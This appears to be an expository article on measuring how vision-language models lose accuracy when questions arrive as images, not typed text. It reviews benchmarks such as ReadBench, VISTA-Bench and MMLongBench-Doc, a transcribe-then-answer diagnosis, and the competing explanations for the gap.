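Both models score five points lower on the image than on the typed text, but the image changed far more of model B's results. Model A's result changed on seven questions and got worse on six of them. An evaluator could look through those six in a few minutes and might find, for example, that they all involve small print. Model B's result changed on 35 questions, with 20 losses and 15 gains, so most of the changes cancel out in its score. Model B could also gain more from a fix, because it can answer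 95 of the questions in at least one form, while model A can answer only 81.

Some of these changes are unrelated to the images, because models often give different answers to the same question on different runs. It therefore makes sense to run the typed version twice. If model B's result also changes on 30 questions between the two typed runs, the image is probably not the main cause.

Van Sprang and colleagues measure this instability with a failure rate:

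failure rate = questions right in some forms but not all / questions right in at least one form

With two forms, the rate is 7/81 (9%) for model A and 35/95 (37%) for model B. The team used three forms and counted only questions whose text the model had transcribed correctly. GPT-5 mini had the lowest failure rate of the 15 models, at 8.7%, while Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, failed 82.3% of the time.

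The clearest case of hidden disagreement is Qwen2.5-VL-7B on newly written systems of equations. It solved 48.0% from typed text and 48.7% from images, a slightly negative modality gap. Yet it gave the same answer in all three forms only 24.7% of the time, so it can have solved at most a quarter of the questions in every form, about half of what the typed score suggests. The team turned off random sampling, but a tiny change in the input can still make a long calculation go wrong. Rewording the typed question might also have changed many of the answers.

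Models also tend to fail on different questions. Clavié and Brand (2025) compared pairs of models in ReadBench, looking at the questions where switching from typed text to an image changed the result for at least one model. The result changed for both models on only about 20 to 35% of these questions, even when the models were from the same family. *TIL*, their blog post about the benchmark, reports that exactly one of the nine models failed on over a third of the questions, and that no question caused more than seven to fail. They conclude that no kind of input causes every model to fail. Random variation would also produce little overlap, so some of these failures may be noise. Either way, the questions one model misreads are a poor guide to what another will misread.

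### How large the gap is

ReadBench tested models that are now several generations old, but its results show how losses can vary with input length. The table gives the change in score when the text came as an image.

| Model | Up to 1 page | 2–3 pages | 4–5 pages | 6–7 pages | 8 or more pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −3.4 | −30.6 | −25.4 | −16.5 | −20.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −2.3 | −26.9 | −24.3 | −2.7 | −23.5 |
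| GPT-4o | −1.5 | −8.6 | −8.3 | −2.5 | −7.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | −5.0 | −11.5 | −7.3 | −1.3 | −5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −2.9 | −1.7 | −5.9 | −12.7 | −12.3 |

These appear to be relative losses, not percentage points, since Clavié and Brand describe Gemini 1.5 Pro's loss of around 30% on two to three pages as a "relative degradation". A model that scores 60% on typed text would score about 42% on images after a relative loss of 30.6%, but about 29% after a loss of 30.6 points.

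Losses were small within one page and often large beyond it, but they didn't grow steadily with length. Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 2.7 on six to seven pages and 23.5 on eight or more. Length is a less likely reason for that jump than the mix of passages, since the two sources of long passages, BABILong and LongBench, make up different shares of each page range. Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 20.6 on BABILong, which hides simple facts in long texts, and only 7.4 on LongBench. On the short exams, losses tended to rise with difficulty. Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 0.9 on MMLU-Redux, 6.1 on MMLU-Pro and 7.8 on GPQA-Diamond.

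A later Gemini model did much better on long inputs. VTCBench-Wild, a part of *VTCBench*, has 2,200 questions about texts of up to about 32,000 tokens, in 99 combinations of font, size and line spacing. Gemini 3 Pro was the only VLM that answered them from both typed text and images:

| Task | Typed | Image |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a stated fact | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Linking a fact to the question | 99.6 | 97.6 |
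| Questions about a long conversation | 64.7 | 58.0 |

The published overall scores are 89.3 for typed text and 87.6 for images, a gap of 1.7 points. But weighting the three typed-text scores by number of questions gives 90.2, so the gap is probably closer to 2.6.

The second task requires inference as well as word matching. For example, a passage might mention a vegan guest called Katie, and the question would ask who can't eat fish. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 11.5% on this task from images, while Qwen3-8B, a text-only model from the same developer, scored 62.3% on typed text. Because the models differ, the 51-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of using images instead of typed text. Qwen3-VL-235B, a larger model in the same series as Qwen3-VL-8B, refused to answer more than 60% of such questions in a related test. Without a typed run of that model, it is unclear whether it would also have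 refused them as typed text.

VISTA-Bench has paired scores for more than 30 models, each tested on the same questions as typed text and as images. Liu and colleagues took 1,500 questions from MMBench, SEED-Bench, MMMU and MMLU, the exam that MMLU-Redux revises. A thousand of them come with a picture, which the model receives in both versions. Nearly all 1,500 are multiple-choice, so guessing scores about 25%.

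| Model | Typed | Image | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 81.9 | 80.3 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 79.6 | 75.5 | 4.1 |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 71.9 | 58.2 | 13.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.5 | 57.8 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 66.7 | 50.8 | 15.9 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | 61.9 | 61.6 | 0.3 |
| NEO-9B-SFT | 59.5 | 28.5 | 31.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 44.3 | 27.6 | 16.7 |

Larger models didn't reliably have smaller gaps. In the InternVL3.5 family, the gap was 10.9 points for the 2-billion-parameter model and 13.7 for the 241-billion-parameter model. GPT-5.2's typed score is oddly low, below those of three large open models. Its settings may not have suited the test, so its gap may be less reliable.

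MiMo-VL-7B-RL, a small open model, has a near-zero overall gap partly because its gains and losses cancel out, as with the invented model B. With images, it scored 1.4 points higher on perception questions and 1.8 higher on questions that combine knowledge with a picture, but 3.0 lower on reasoning questions and 1.4 lower on knowledge questions without a picture. These changes are still small, and the model clearly reads rendered questions well.

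The gap persists in more recent models, mainly on hard questions. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (Lau, Nguyen and Low, 2026) tested three of them on 500 mathematics problems (MATH-500) and the GPQA-Diamond questions, shown as images of black type on a white background.

| Model | MATH-500, typed | MATH-500, image | GPQA-Diamond, typed | GPQA-Diamond, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 95.9 | 93.8 | 82.0 | 77.8 |
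| Qwen3.6-27B | 97.0 | 94.2 | 73.9 | 65.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 96.7 | 94.0 | 76.1 | 66.0 |

The average gap between typed and image scores was 2.5 points on the mathematics problems and 7.5 on GPQA-Diamond. The models scored near 100 on the typed mathematics problems, so even a 2.5-point gap is a large relative increase in errors. Qwen3.6-27B's error rate almost doubled, from 3.0% with typed text to 5.8% with images.

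*VLMs Read Aloud* (Shi, 2026) reports the newest paired results. In October 2026, Shi tested GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 on short passages with characters 15 pixels high. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 81.0% from typed text and 72.6% from images, and Gemini 4 scored 85.2% and 84.1%. The test had only 90 questions, and Shi counted only those whose answer the model had transcribed correctly, so GPT-6.1 Sol's gap is seven questions and Gemini 4's is one. That is too few to rank the two models with confidence. No one appears to have published paired scores for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

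### How much depends on the rendering

A published gap between scores on typed text and on images of the same text depends on which images the benchmark uses. Liu and colleagues set 562 of VISTA-Bench's 1,500 questions in 9-point type, at about one pixel per point. They set 479 in Brush Script, a typeface that imitates handwriting. The overall gap for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking was 3.1 points, but it was 7.7 for the 9-point questions and 9.2 for those in Brush Script. In large, plain type the gap almost disappeared, and scores were sometimes slightly higher on images than on typed text. A benchmark with fewer questions in Brush Script would probably have reported a smaller gap for the same model.

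In an earlier trial on MMLU with two other models, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, accuracy rose with type size up to 32 to 48 points, then levelled off or fell slightly. At 64 points, lines break so often that less text fits in the same space. Arial, Times New Roman and Cambria gave similar results. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 76.0% on typed text, compared with 68.5% on images in Arial and 64.5% on images in Brush Script at that size.

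Line width and margins matter less, but they can still change a close ranking. In the standard 800-pixel-wide layout, the gap was 6.7 points for Qwen3-VL-8B and 9.1 for InternVL3.5-8B. When the team narrowed the image to 512 pixels, the gaps became 8.6 and 7.2. A two-point difference between two models' gaps therefore means little unless it holds in several layouts.

The size at which letters become large enough depends on the task. *VTCBench* tried several sizes on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with passages of about 1,000 tokens:

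| Font size | Finding a stated fact | Linking a fact to the question |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73.6 | 20.0 |
| 12 | 86.1 | 27.6 |
| 14 | 99.4 | 31.3 |
| 16 | 98.8 | 36.7 |
| 20 | 100.0 | 46.4 |

Accuracy at finding a fact was almost perfect from font size 14, while scores on the harder task were still rising at size 20. At size 16, increasing the line height from 1.2 to 2 times the font size raised the harder task's score from 36.7 to 50.2. An evaluator who chooses a font size by checking that the model can find a word on the page may choose one that is too small for questions that need reasoning.

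This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that resolution barely affected Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores on ReadBench, but the two results come from different models and tasks. If resolution has little effect on one model's scores, that is weak grounds for using small images with another.

Enlarging an image can help a model read text as well as see fine detail in photographs. When Shi enlarged small images of text so that the characters grew from 15 to 24 pixels, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from the images rose from 64% to 81% on questions it could answer from typed text. The larger images took 2.6 times as many tokens.

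A model can look much worse when the provider shrinks the image. VTCBench's standard images are 896 pixels square, and the API scaled them down to 768 for GPT-5. With those images, GPT-5 found 45.6% of the facts in passages of about 1,000 tokens. With images that were already 768 pixels square and had larger type, it found 81.9%. The second set also had fewer words per token, so resizing accounts for only part of the difference.

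The prompt affects the gap too. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, Lyu and colleagues measured a gap of 7.4 points for Qwen2-VL-7B when they asked for the answer directly and 5.1 points when they asked for step-by-step reasoning. The gap narrowed almost entirely because the score on images rose.

Someone testing a model for their own use can narrow these choices by copying the conditions of that use. For a menu app, that might mean a typed question, an image at the resolution the app sends, and letters as small as they will be after the provider resizes the image. Running the same questions in two or three layouts and reporting the range takes little more work than a single run and shows how much the gap depends on the rendering.

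### What the gap measures

The modality gap is the accuracy a model loses when it receives text as an image instead of as typed text. A model that scores poorly on typed text has less accuracy to lose, so a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean it reads images better. On VISTA-Bench, LLaVA-1.5-7B had a gap of 16.7 points and NEO-9B-SFT had a gap of 31.0, but both scored within four points of guessing when the questions came as images. LLaVA's gap was smaller because it answered fewer of the typed questions correctly.

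Dividing the gap by the most a model could lose makes the comparison fairer:

share lost = gap / (typed score − score from guessing)

By this measure, LLaVA lost 87% of its margin over guessing, NEO lost 90%, GPT-5.2 lost 26% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview lost 3%.

A small or negative gap can also come from a poor typed score. In ReadBench, GPT-4o scored 3.2 higher on GPQA-Diamond with images than with typed text. Clavié and Brand suspect that GPT-4o's typed score had fallen since the model's release, while its handling of images had improved. Reporting both scores next to the gap lets readers see which one changed.

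A model that scores as well on images as on typed text may still fail on a real menu. Most of these tests use freshly rendered type with even lighting, while a photographed menu can have glare, creases and prices in a far column. The typed version of a menu also needs some way to show which price belongs to which dish. If the evaluator types "Mushroom risotto, £14.50" on one line, they have already matched the price to the dish, so the typed score shows how the model would do if it read the layout perfectly. If the evaluator types all the dishes and then all the prices, the typed score may fall enough to close the gap, even though the model reads the photograph no better than before.

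## Finding out whether text was misread or read and not used

The modality gap doesn't show where the loss occurs. In the frangipane tart example, the model may have misread "frangipane", or it may have read the word and failed to use it. A sharper photograph helps a model that misreads, but a model that doesn't use what it has read may only need to write out the text before answering.

### Transcribe, check, answer again

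The model's own transcript can separate these cases. After asking the question about the image, the evaluator takes four more steps:

1. In a new conversation, send the image and ask for a transcript. Shi used the prompt "Transcribe all the text in this image exactly, line by line."
2. Search the transcript for the words that the answer depends on, such as "frangipane".
3. In another new conversation, paste in the transcript without the image and ask the question.
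4. Ask the question once more with the correct text typed in.

For a question that the model got wrong from the image, the results point to different faults:

| Needed words in the transcript | Answer from the transcript | Answer from typed text | Probable fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong | Wrong | Right | Misreading |
| Present | Right | Right | Read but not used |
| Present | Wrong | Right | The transcript lost something else, often the layout |
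| Present | Wrong | Wrong | Reasoning or knowledge |

For example, if the transcript has "frangipani", which is a flower, the model misread the menu.

The search in step 2 needs a list of required words for every question. Shi counted a question as recognised if the reference answer appeared word for word in the transcript. This works when the answer is copied from the page, but it wouldn't work for the tart, because the page never mentions nuts. For prices, it has the same weakness as MOTBench's string search, so a menu test should look for the dish and its price on the same line.

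It is safer to check one transcript and have the model answer from another. If the same transcript is used for both, the check selects transcripts that happened to come out well, and the model gets credit for answering from them. Shi therefore asked for a second transcript with a different prompt and used it only for the check. The question should also stay out of the image. When Sun and colleagues asked two models to transcribe 300 images of exam questions, 15 of the replies followed the instructions printed in the image instead of transcribing them.

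Over a whole set of questions, the size of the "read but not used" fault is the read–use gap:

read–use gap = accuracy from the model's own transcript − accuracy from the image

Both accuracies cover only the questions whose evidence the model transcribed correctly. Here are invented results for 100 questions, showing how many the model got right:

| Input | 85 questions transcribed correctly | 15 questions transcribed wrongly | Total |
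|---|---|---|---|
| Typed text | 70 | 8 | 78 |
| Own transcript | 68 | 4 | 72 |
| Image | 56 | 4 | 60 |

The modality gap is 18 points, and the read–use gap is 14 points (12 of 85 questions). Of the 18 questions lost, the model misread four and answered 12 correctly when working from its transcript. The other two were lost in the transcript for some other reason. Fixing the misreadings alone would recover less than a quarter of the loss.

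### Models that skip the working

In March 2026, Sun and colleagues ran a version of this diagnosis on seven models and seven datasets. They compared five setups: typed text, an image containing everything, an image with typed instructions, and two in which the model first transcribed the image. In one of these, it answered in the same reply. In the other, it answered from its transcript in a separate conversation, as in the procedure above. Five datasets were text-only tests that the team rendered in black on a white canvas. The other two used real pages from PDF research papers and Wikipedia.

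The largest losses came on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. The last column gives the scores when the team added "Please think step-by-step." to the text in the image.

| Model, GSM8K | Typed | Image | Own transcript | Image with step-by-step request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6 | 30.7 | 94.8 | 87.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0 | 42.5 | 87.9 | 70.6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.3 | 95.3 | 94.5 | 95.5 |
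| Pixtral-12B | 3.8 | 8.1 | 55.1 | 73.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8 | 96.5 | 68.2 | Not tested |

Qwen3-VL-8B lost 63 points when it answered from the image and regained all of them when it answered from its own transcript, so it can't have misread much. When given images, it stopped showing its working, and its replies averaged 32 characters, compared with 617 for typed problems. One problem asked how fast a hiker must walk to reach a given average speed. From typed text, the model wrote 593 characters of working and got the right answer, 6 miles per hour. From the image, it wrote only a wrong answer, 12.

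Image input made most models' replies 8.6 to 85 times shorter, and Sun and colleagues conclude that the modality gap arises mainly because models tend not to reason when given images. Asking for step-by-step reasoning improved results, which supports this conclusion, although those runs also differed slightly in rendering and settings.

Short replies don't explain why InternVL3-8B scored lower on images than on typed problems. On GSM8K, its replies averaged 131 words for typed problems and 142 for images, yet it scored 35 points lower on images. On MMLU, the multi-subject exam, its replies were 25 times longer for images because it often copied out the question first, and it still scored 26 points lower.

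Pixtral's typed score of 3.8 illustrates a problem with step 4. The model usually gave a bare answer to the typed problems, but it can solve most of them, since it scored 73.2 from images when asked to work step by step. A typed score measures what a model can do only if the prompt allows it to show its working. GPT-5.2's 68.2 is harder to explain. The model read the images well enough to score 96.5, so the fault must have been in its transcripts or in how it answered from them. An evaluator who tested only from transcripts would have blamed its reasoning.

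### Does poor transcription predict wrong answers?

Sun and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.163 between the word error rate of the models' transcripts and the models' accuracy when answering from those transcripts. If misreading caused most errors, one would expect a strongly negative correlation, because more mistakes in the transcript should mean fewer right answers.

That figure is weaker evidence than it looks because each point is one model on one dataset, so the calculation mixes easy tests with hard ones. Most open models scored between 30% and 46% on the graduate-level GPQA and above 85% on ARC, a set of school science questions, and any plausible difference in transcription would be too small to mask that gap. Word error rate, like edit distance, also barely changes when a single digit is wrong, even if that digit changes the answer. *Same Semantics, Different Paths* (2026),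 a paper on training VLMs to treat the two forms of text alike, cites other benchmarks in which good OCR did not directly lead to good results on tasks with rendered text.

The team's handwriting test is more convincing because it compares individual questions. Changing the font moved accuracy by up to 38 points, and a typeface that imitates handwriting lowered it the most. Two models then transcribed 50 images in that typeface from each of three datasets. They got 0.9% to 6.1% of the words wrong, and whether a transcript had errors was not significantly related to whether the model had answered that question correctly. With 50 questions per test, only a fairly strong relationship would have been detectable. Still, if a model transcribes 98% of the words but answers half of the questions, clearer lettering probably won't solve its problem.

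The error analysis adds less. GPT-5.2 sorted 5,245 wrong answers into categories, and human reviewers checked the scheme. Calculation errors made up 16.7% of the errors from images and 11.1% of those from typed text, but this difference was no longer significant once the team matched the benchmarks. Factual and logical errors made up similar shares of both. The scheme also has no category for misread characters, only one for misunderstanding the question. When a reply is just "12", nobody can tell whether the model misread a number or added wrongly.

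### Real pages and typed text

On QASPER, a set of questions about research papers, all five models in Sun and colleagues' main comparison scored higher when given the original PDF pages than when given typed text. GPT-5.2 scored 51.9 with typed text and 77.3 with the PDF pages, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 30.5 and 64.4. The researchers suggest that models saw many such pages in training and are less used to artificial renderings.

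The rest of the results fit that explanation poorly. On the full set of QASPER questions, GPT-5.2 scored 55.4 from typed text, 75.2 from the PDFs and 71.6 from plain renderings of the text. Since the plain renderings did nearly as well as the PDFs, most of the gain doesn't come from how a real page looks. It may not be a gain in reading at all, because those scores come from an LLM judge. When the team instead measured how many words GPT-5.2's answers shared with the reference answers, it scored 29.2 from typed text and 28.3 from the PDFs. Perhaps the typed prompts led to answers in a form that the judge marked down.

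On the Wikipedia questions, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 95.0 from typed text, 95.5 from a clean rendering and 84.5 from screenshots of the real pages. There were only 100 questions, and part of the drop may have occurred because the screenshots sometimes cut off content or differed in wording from the typed passage.

### Training a model to show its working

If a model can solve a problem from typed text, its own solution can serve as a training example for the image. Sun and colleagues call this self-distillation. They ran a model on typed training questions, kept the replies that reached the right answer, and paired each with an image of the same question. They then trained the model to produce that reply from the image, updating the language model but not the visual encoder. The training used about 7,000 examples and took two to three hours on one graphics processor.

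| Qwen3-VL-8B | Typed, before | Image, before | Typed, after | Image, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, after training on GSM8K | 93.6 | 30.7 | 94.1 | 92.7 |
| MMLU, after training on GSM8K | 78.4 | 71.0 | 75.5 | 72.7 |
| MMLU, after training on MMLU | 78.4 | 71.0 | 72.2 | 71.7 |

The remedy worked almost perfectly on GSM8K. Training on MMLU cut the gap between typed and image scores there from 7.4 points to 0.5, but mostly because the typed score fell by six points, while the image score rose by less than one. InternVL3-8B did better after training on GSM8K, with its MMLU score rising from 33.9 to 68.0 on images and from 59.8 to 75.2 on typed text.

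Training on all the model's replies, including the wrong ones, lowered the image score on GSM8K by only about a point. This suggests that the model was learning a habit of working problems out rather than the answers themselves. The image score reached 92.7 with the encoder frozen, so the encoder's visual tokens must already have carried the text of the problems. Training only the encoder still raised the score to 85.3, so the result doesn't show that the language model alone was at fault. Sun and colleagues describe their evidence for the reasoning explanation as not fully causal.

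### The read–use gap in twelve models

Shi's November 2026 test used 300 questions that needed little reasoning. Each came with only the passages that contained the answer, so the model didn't have to search for them. Shi rendered the passages as an image with characters about 6 pixels high, then enlarged that image so the characters were 9, 15 and 24 pixels high. Enlarging adds visual tokens but no detail. Models had to answer in a short phrase from the typed passages, from the image and from their own transcript of it.

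The table below gives the results at 15 pixels for seven of the 12 models. The accuracy columns cover only the questions that each model recognised, so they aren't comparable from row to row. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 were tested on 90 questions instead of 300.

| Model | Evidence recognised | Typed | Own transcript | Image | Read–use gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 62% | 57.0 | 52.7 | 41.4 | 11.3 |
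| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84% | 70.8 | 66.4 | 55.7 | 10.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 88% | 74.6 | 73.5 | 59.5 | 14.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 80% | 68.0 | 66.0 | 58.9 | 7.1 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 65% | 80.6 | 68.4 | 69.9 | −1.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93% | 81.0 | 76.2 | 72.6 | 3.6 |
| Gemini 4 | 98% | 85.2 | 81.8 | 84.1 | −2.3 |

On these questions, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 15.1 points lower when it read the text from an image than when the text was typed. It recovered 10.7 of those points when it answered from its own transcript. Larger Qwen models recognised more of the text but were no better at using it. The gap between image and typed text was statistically significant in all six models that answer without thinking first.

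The newest models have little or no gap between their scores from the image and from the transcript. GPT-6.1 Sol's gap is three questions out of 84, and Gemini 4 did better from the image by two questions out of 88, so both differences could be chance. Both models scored a few points lower from the transcript than from typed text.

Most of Qwen3-VL-8B's wrong answers from the image were other names in the same passage, such as Brazil where the answer was Germany. To rule out general knowledge, Shi also tested the model on made-up records of people with passwords, cities and pets. It scored 98.4% from its transcript and 83.0% from the image. About half of its errors from the image were values belonging to another person or field. Another 29% were near-miss spellings of the right value, which the model had spelled correctly in the transcript. The gap between the two scores therefore reflects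 not only failures to use text but also some misreading that happens only when the model has to answer.

Asking for a transcript might also make the model attend more closely to the image than it does when answering. To check this, Shi examined the internal states of Qwen3-VL-8B while it answered, using a technique that converts the state at each layer into the words it most resembles. The words of the answer were as detectable in the visual tokens when the model answered wrongly as when it answered correctly.

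The same technique suggests that the words go unused because the model recognizes them too late. Qwen3-VL-8B has 36 layers and uses the evidence mainly between layers 14 and 30. Its internal states for the letters in the image only start to resemble words at layer 24. About 81% of the image's contribution to the answer comes before layer 30, where that resemblance is halfway to its peak. Typed text doesn't have this problem because it arrives as words. But when Shi copied the later, more word-like states into earlier layers, accuracy fell, so the explanation remains unproven.

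### What thinking contributes

Some VLMs write out a train of thought before they answer, and these "thinking" models had smaller gaps or none in Shi's test. When Shi forced two of them to skip thinking, the gap rose from −1.5 to 11.2 points for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking and from 6.0 to 13.1 points for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. With thinking on, the models had quoted the passage word for word in nearly nine in ten of their trains of thought.

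To find out which part of the thinking helped, Shi edited it, put the edited version back and had the model answer from the image.

| Thinking put back | GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.8 | 51.5 |
| All of it | 67.9 | 67.5 |
| Only the answer the model had reached | 62.7 | 64.4 |
| Only the quotations from the passage | 61.1 | 62.6 |
| The quotations without the answer | 52.8 | 50.3 |
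| The reasoning without quotations or answer | 47.7 | 52.8 |

The benefit disappears when the answer is removed from the thinking. The model may have already found the answer during its full train of thought and may just be copying it from the edited versions. Shi tested for copying by replacing the thinking with a single name or number. The two models adopted the correct answer 90% and 94% of the time, but a wrong item from the same passage only 23% and 37% of the time. They evidently check the suggestion against the image, but this doesn't show how the thinking found the answer.

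The transcript result is stronger evidence, because the model writes the transcript before seeing the question and so can't single out the answer. The two models scored 63.2 and 62.0 when they worked from their transcripts without thinking, about two-thirds of the way from their no-thinking scores to their full-thinking scores.

### A prediction made in advance

Shi also preregistered predictions for a test in which eight models answered 576 questions from MMLongBench-Doc, the set of long PDFs. Each model saw the whole document at low resolution, plus two pages selected by a program and given either as sharper images or as the model's own transcript. Shi predicted that models with a larger read–use gap would gain more from the transcript.

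Models with a larger gap tended to gain more, with a rank correlation of 0.86, compared with 0.38 for the share of text that a model recognised. The uncertainty interval for the 0.86 is wide, from 0.24 to 0.95, because there were only eight models and four of them are Qwen models.

Shi also predicted that models would do better from the transcript than from the image whenever the read–use gap was above three points, but this was right for only three of seven models. At 144 dots per inch, a normal resolution for a scan, six of the eight did worse from the transcript than from the image, and the largest gain was 1.6 points. So the gap can help rank models by how much they would benefit from transcribing first, but an evaluator can't use it to decide whether a given model should.

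### Three explanations

Researchers have proposed three reasons why models do worse with text in images. Liu and colleagues, who made VISTA-Bench, mainly blame limited perception, meaning that models struggle to make out the text. Sun and colleagues blame suppressed reasoning, and Shi blames words that the model recognises but doesn't use. All three found that models can do better when text from an image is given back to them as typed characters, but this result fits all three explanations.

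Liu and colleagues ran separate OCR programs on their images and gave the output to the VLMs. With the best program, Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 52.3 to 56.0, against 59.1 for the original typed text, and InternVL3.5-8B rose from 50.2 to 56.9, against 59.3. The team takes these gains as support for the perception explanation and the remaining gap as a sign that something else matters too. But the swap gives the VLM a better reading of the text and also gives it the text as characters, so a model that had read the image perfectly but failed to use the text would have improved as well. The remaining gap could come from OCR mistakes, since both models scored far below their image scores with a poor program, Tesseract.

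When a model answers from its own transcript of an image, the quality of the reading stays the same and only the form of the input changes. If it does better, limited perception can't be the full explanation for its errors on the image. But if the model is free to write as much as it likes, we can't tell whether it had failed to use the words it read or had reasoned less because they came as an image. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-VL-8B may have done better from its transcript because it had the words as text, or because typed text prompted it to show its working. Asking for step-by-step working has the same problem, since a model that works through a problem usually restates the numbers in it.

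The test that separates all three compares the model's short answer from the image with the short answer it gives from its own transcript, with no working allowed.

| Explanation | Expected result with short answers |
|---|---|
| Limited perception | The transcript does no better than the image, because it contains the same misreadings |
| Suppressed reasoning | The transcript does no better, because the model skips the working either way |
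| Unused words | The transcript does clearly better |

Shi ran the main experiment this way, and the transcript did clearly better. In a related test with Qwen3-VL-8B, transcribing the passage before answering raised accuracy by 7.6 points, while reasoning freely raised it by 3.0, which could be chance. The gain from transcribing wasn't just due to the extra tokens before the answer. Accuracy was 6.1 points higher when the reply started with the model's own transcript than when it started with an equally long row of dots, and 12.2 points higher than when it started with the transcript for a different question.

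Shi's questions ask for a fact stated in a passage, so there was little reasoning to suppress. GSM8K problems take between two and eight steps, and a model that answers without working through them will fail many of the problems even if it uses the text well. Each of the two explanations probably holds for its own kind of task. Limited perception matters most when the type is small.

### How many pixels a letter needs

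On questions it could answer from typed text, Qwen3-VL-8B recognised 49% of the evidence when characters were 9 pixels in size and 86% when they were 15. Larger characters improved recognition only a little. Its answers from the image kept improving up to 24 pixels, where the read–use gap was down to 3.8 points. At that size, the gap for the larger Qwen3-VL-32B was still 5.8 points.

Shi found a similar pattern on real document pages. When the evidence for a question was text, Qwen3-VL-8B scored the same from the transcript as from the image at 144 dots per inch, but 7.2 points higher from the transcript at 72 and 25.8 points higher at 48. When the evidence was in pictures, it scored lower from the transcript at every resolution, since there was little text to transcribe. When the evidence was in the page layout, it scored 13.9 points lower from the transcript at 144 dots per inch.

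These results seem to conflict with ReadBench, where resolution hardly mattered between 72 and 300 dots per inch (font sizes of 12 to 50 pixels). Shi suggests that the scores stayed flat because recognition had already levelled off. But for Qwen3-VL-8B, 12 pixels is on the steep part of the curve, and its answers from images should have kept improving up to about 144 dots per inch.

The simplest explanation is the choice of model, since Clavié and Brand varied the resolution only for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini 4 has no read–use gap at 15 pixels, and Gemini 2.0 Flash may also have needed fewer pixels than Qwen does. The images also differ. ReadBench renders its letters at their final size, while Shi's 15-pixel letters are blurred enlargements of 6-pixel ones, so a clean 12-pixel letter may be easier to read than one of Shi's. In ReadBench's multiple-choice tests, only the answer options were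 in the image.

ReadBench's main results come from 15.5-pixel type, almost exactly the size at which Qwen3-VL-8B recognised most of the text but used it poorly. Larger images might therefore have removed some of the losses that ReadBench reports for the older Qwen models.

Comparing thresholds between papers is difficult because they measure letters differently.

| Study | What it specifies | Font size in pixels |
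|---|---|---|
| Clavié and Brand | 12-point type at 72 to 300 dots per inch | 12 to 50 |
| Liu and colleagues | 9- to 48-point type at 72.27 dots per inch | 9 to 48 |
| Shi | "Character height" | About 6 to 24, if this means font size |
| Sun and colleagues | A canvas of 1,280 by 720 pixels, also scaled down | Can't be worked out from the canvas |

Shi's character height is probably closer to font size than to the height of a capital letter. Shi matches 24 pixels to a page at 144 dots per inch, as the formula does for 12-point type, and a capital in that type is about 17 pixels high. But Shi also matches 6 pixels to 48 dots per inch, where the formula gives 8, so the thresholds could be off by a third, and they come mostly from one model.

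An evaluator can find the threshold for another model by running the diagnosis at two image sizes, such as the size users send and an enlargement with a font size of at least 24 pixels after the provider resizes the image. If the larger image corrects both the transcript and the answer, the model was misreading the text. If the transcript was already right and only the answer improves, the model was reading the text but not using it.

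## Testing documents of dozens of pages

A model that reads single pages well can still fail on a sixty-page annual report. To find when the number of branches first fell, for example, it has to pick out the right pages and may have to add up figures from separate regional tables. If the report gives no branch numbers, the model should answer that the information is missing instead of giving a plausible year.

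The images also have to fit into the request. At 144 dots per inch (dpi), sixty A4 pages take about 157,000 visual tokens on a current Claude model, which cost about 63 cents per question at the Opus 5.5 price. Providers limit the number of images too. In October 2025, Anthropic allowed 100 per API request, and it rejected any image over 2,000 pixels on a side if the request had more than 20 images. Evaluators therefore often shrink pages, join several into one image or leave some out, and any of these can change the result.

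### MMLongBench-Doc and LongDocURL

Ma, Zang and colleagues (2024) built MMLongBench-Doc from financial reports, academic papers, brochures and other PDFs. The 135 documents have a median length of 28 pages and an average of 47.5. Ten annotators wrote or revised 1,082 questions (Pottanigari and colleagues used a version with 1,091). The evidence is running text for 305 questions, pictures for 304, tables for 218, charts for 178 and page layout for 119, and some questions need more than one kind. The team gave GPT-4o the questions without the documents and removed the 94 it answered correctly.

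The model answers in its own words, GPT-4o reduces the reply to a short answer, and fixed rules score that answer against the reference. The 2024 results below are for two models that received one image per page.

| Questions | Number | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer on one page | 494 | 54.5 | 21.1 |
| Answer needs several pages | 365 | 41.5 | 11.1 |
| No answer in the document | 223 | 20.2 | 69.2 |
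| All | 1,082 | 42.8 | 28.2 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro often refused to answer, and about half of its total score came from the unanswerable questions. A model that refused every question would score 20.6%, higher than any of the ten open models in the study. Ma and colleagues also report an F1 score to balance answerable and unanswerable questions, but the three separate scores are easier to interpret.

To see how much of the difficulty came from length, the team also tested the models on the answerable questions with only the pages that contained the evidence. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained more than 20 points and GPT-4o about 10. Gemini still reached only about 40%, so finding the right pages was not its only problem. People scored 65.8% on a sample of 238 questions, which suggests that a perfect score isn't a realistic target.

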